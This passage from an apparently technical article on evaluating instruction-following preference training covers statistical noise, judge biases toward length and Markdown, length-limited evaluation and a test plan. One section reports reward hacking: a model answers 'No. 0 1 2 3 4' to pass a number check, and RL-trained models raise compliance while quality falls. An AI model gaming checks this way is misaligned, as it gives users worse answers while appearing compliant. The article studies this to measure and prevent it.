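M-LIFT's losses of 0.27 and 0.28 are about 1.3 times this figure. Treated as independent, they have a combined p-value of about 0.06. The calculation may overstate the noise, because a judge's quirks on particular questions also partly cancel. But it leaves out variation between training runs, and Sun and colleagues report only one run per method. Their result suggests, but doesn't establish, that M-LIFT lowers answer quality.

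LIFT's results don't rule out a drop in answer quality either, because a test this noisy could easily miss a real drop of 0.2. The test would need about 380 questions to detect a drop of 0.27 four times out of five.

### Compliance and the six-line limerick

On IFEval, Sun and colleagues' two methods based on checkable instructions clearly helped. The first figure is the percentage of prompts in which the model met every instruction, and the second is the percentage of single instructions met:

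| Model | Ordinary DPO | MuSC | M-LIFT | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26.30 / 36.78 | 27.39 / 38.83 | 35.00 / 46.15 | 42.65 / 54.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.26 / 59.13 | 48.53 / 58.90 | 56.30 / 64.54 | 57.54 / 66.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.04 / 75.00 | 64.88 / 74.46 | 70.40 / 78.52 | 71.51 / 79.24 |

MAPL is far ahead of M-LIFT on the smallest model. On the other two, it leads by 1.2 and 1.1 points when scored on whole prompts, a difference of six or seven prompts. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points when the same model is tested several times on an Arabic version of IFEval. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so these leads could easily be due to chance. IFEval has 541 prompts, but the percentages for ordinary DPO are consistent with a total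 of 540 and those for MAPL with 544, so the evaluation code probably dropped or repeated a few.

MAPL's large lead over M-LIFT in the reward-model test nearly disappears here for the two larger models, which supports the suspicion that the earlier test favoured MAPL. For models of this size, the better reason to use MAPL is that it may preserve answer quality.

A compliance score can reveal very little about an answer, as MAPL's limerick about Sarah shows. Sun and colleagues present the poem as a success, but it has six lines instead of five, and only the first two rhyme. Sarah lives in a town where it is always 90°F, yet she dances "underneath the blazing chill". M-LIFT's poem has five lines but doesn't follow a limerick's rhyme scheme either. A line count would catch the extra line in MAPL's poem, but someone has to read the poem to notice its other faults.

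The same problem occurs in much larger models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), three model judges scored answers to IFBench prompts against the original request alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 9.33 out of 10 on one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Across leading models, higher compliance tended to go with lower quality.

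They then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using programs that checked compliance to assign the rewards. Average compliance rose from 27.0 to 44.9, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. These models didn't learn from preference pairs, so the figures aren't evidence about M-LIFT, but it would be useful with any method to break down the change in quality by whether the model passed the check before and after training. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because certain instructions force a worse answer. On prompts where the model passed both times, quality still fell by 1.26 points, even though its earlier answers had shown that it could comply with less loss of quality.

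A developer can also include content requirements in the score. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training set unrelated to length-instruction fine-tuning, does this, so a well-formatted document with no meaningful content gets almost no credit.

### Length and style in judges' scores

AlpacaEval 2 uses a regression to correct for answer length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. AlpacaEval 2 then sets that difference to zero. The correction raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

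But a developer can still change the length-controlled win rate without changing the model. When Yuan and colleagues gave one LIFT model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stricter and looser length limits, its score ranged from 23% to 29%. That spread is about twice the largest difference between LIFT and ordinary DPO on the same score.

Length and content are hard to separate. A judge may prefer the 180-word houseplant answer to the 120-word one because it covers drainage, and that preference isn't a bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides a win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which depends on length. The paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so it doesn't have to predict what the judge would have preferred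 if the lengths had been equal.

A length correction doesn't remove the effect of formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the Markdown answer, and, in a separate test, a longer answer padded with filler. A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always chose it:

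| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the Markdown answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers hardly mattered. These judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

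A judge's preference for Markdown could distort a test of M-LIFT, which can add instructions about bullet points or highlighted sections. If the trained model then formats its ordinary answers more heavily, the judge may score them higher even though the content is no better. Converting both answers to plain text before judging avoids this. The conversion would be wrong only when the user asked for the formatting.

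Judges also differ in strictness and in which models they favour. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.39 with one judge and 5.99 with another. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it judged itself, but came last when the five judges' results were combined. Comparing two versions of a model with the same judge removes differences in strictness, but the result can still reflect that judge's preference for a style that only one version has.

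### Length-instructed evaluation

Yuan and colleagues counter length bias by stating a length limit in the prompt. Three strong models first answer each request without a limit. The shortest answer becomes the reference, and its length becomes the limit for the model under test. If the tested answer exceeds the limit, it loses automatically, as in LIFT's training data. Otherwise, a judge that sees only the original request picks the winner. The tested answer can't win by being longer, because the reference is already as long as the limit allows.

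The table gives the results on 802 AlpacaEval prompts, with ordinary DPO first and LIFT second. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Limits exceeded | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12.2% → 14.6% |
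| Llama-3-8B, base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 11.9% → 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27.0% → 26.4% |

For the two base models, nearly all of LIFT's higher win rate comes from keeping to the limit. Answers within the limit were about as good after LIFT as after ordinary DPO, so there is no evidence in this column that LIFT keeps to the limit by making answers much worse. However, the two versions kept to the limit on different prompts, and the prompts where ordinary DPO did so may have been easier.

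A single score that combines compliance and quality can mislead. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo won only 29.9% of the comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct won 38.5%. But GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 46.1% of the limits. Counting only the comparisons in which each model complied, it won about 55% and the Llama model won 43%. Which model is better depends on whether the user's limit is strict. Developers should report how often a model breaks the limit separately from its win rate when it complies, and they can do the same for other checkable instructions.

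### A test plan

A developer who wants to know whether augmentation has lowered answer quality could run these tests:

| Part of the plan | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO with as many training steps | harm from longer training, not from the new pairs |
| Augmentation without the reversed pairs | harm from label reversal itself |
| Several training seeds | a difference no larger than chance between runs |
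| Ordinary prompts | a general loss of semantic quality |
| The same prompts with added instructions | answers that comply but neglect the request |
| New kinds of instruction and new wording | learning the training templates by heart |
| Questions with known answers | false claims and weaker reasoning |
| Conversations of three or more turns | a decline in later turns, as ordinary DPO showed in the experiments with Bidirectional Preference Synthesis |
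| Output length | answers that are always short, or that fail to stop |
| Diversity | repetition, or nearly the same answer every time |
| Blind human comparison | gains that exist only in the judge's scores |

With equal training steps, the ordinary pairs repeat more often than the augmented ones, so the baseline may overfit. Saving checkpoints during training and comparing the methods at both their best and last checkpoints shows whether this happened. The best checkpoint for every method should be chosen using the same validation prompts.

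For the number of seeds, let s be the standard deviation between training runs and d the difference to detect. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level takes about

k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

runs of each method. If s is 1 point on IFEval, a difference of 2 points needs four runs and a difference of 1 point needs 16. Very small samples need slightly more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, so a single run can mislead even on a large benchmark. More seeds can't replace more questions, though. As *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) points out, repeated runs on the same questions don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

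To test how added instructions affect answer quality, the developer should give the model each request once alone and once with instructions, and have the judge score both answers against the request alone. Suppose a model trained with ordinary DPO scores 8.0 without instructions and 7.0 with them, while the augmented model scores 7.9 and 5.5. The two models score almost the same without instructions, but adding instructions lowers the augmented model's score by 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary model. A test without instructions would miss this difference. The developer should also compare quality on the prompts where both models follow the instructions, since a model can keep its answers good by ignoring them.

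IFBench tests models on unfamiliar instructions, provided that the training data contain none of its instruction types. Leaving a whole category of instructions out of training is a stricter test. Pyatkin and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning. The IFEval score fell most when they left out length or keyword instructions, and hardly at all when they left out instructions about letter case or format. Training on one kind of instruction therefore doesn't always help with another.

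Mathematics problems and factual questions with known answers can be scored without a judge, so they would settle whether the losses in LIFT's MT-Bench results are real. Some of these questions should have a tight word limit, because a model may drop a warning or a step of reasoning to save space. The developer should also report the average answer length, the spread of lengths, and the share of answers that reach the output limit.

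A simple measure of repetition within an answer is the share of its two-word sequences that are distinct. In one failed variant that Yoon and colleagues tried, this share fell from 0.713 to 0.177 while compliance rose. Longer texts naturally repeat more, so measuring within windows of, say, 50 words is fairer. To test variety between answers, the developer can sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them.

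**Judges.** A judge's scores from a single run are particularly unstable when the model's answers also vary between runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one judge-scored test of tool use gave results from 57.9% to 76.8%, even though the setup and the 95 tasks stayed the same. *MARO* (2026) handles such noise by generating every answer three times and comparing systems question by question. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating several judges over the questions, which costs no more than using one. The same judge should score both model versions' answers to a question.

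**People.** People can compare two models' answers to the full prompt using the same blind procedure as for spot-checking training pairs. If they prefer one model's answers 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Detecting a 55% preference with the same probability takes nearly 800.

People also respond to presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French public arena where users compare anonymous answers. Each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, other style features and the models involved. Adjusting the ranking for length and style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with tests of ability. This may be because good answers tend to be well formatted.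 The developer should therefore publish both the raw and the adjusted human preference, and read a sample of answers where the two disagree.
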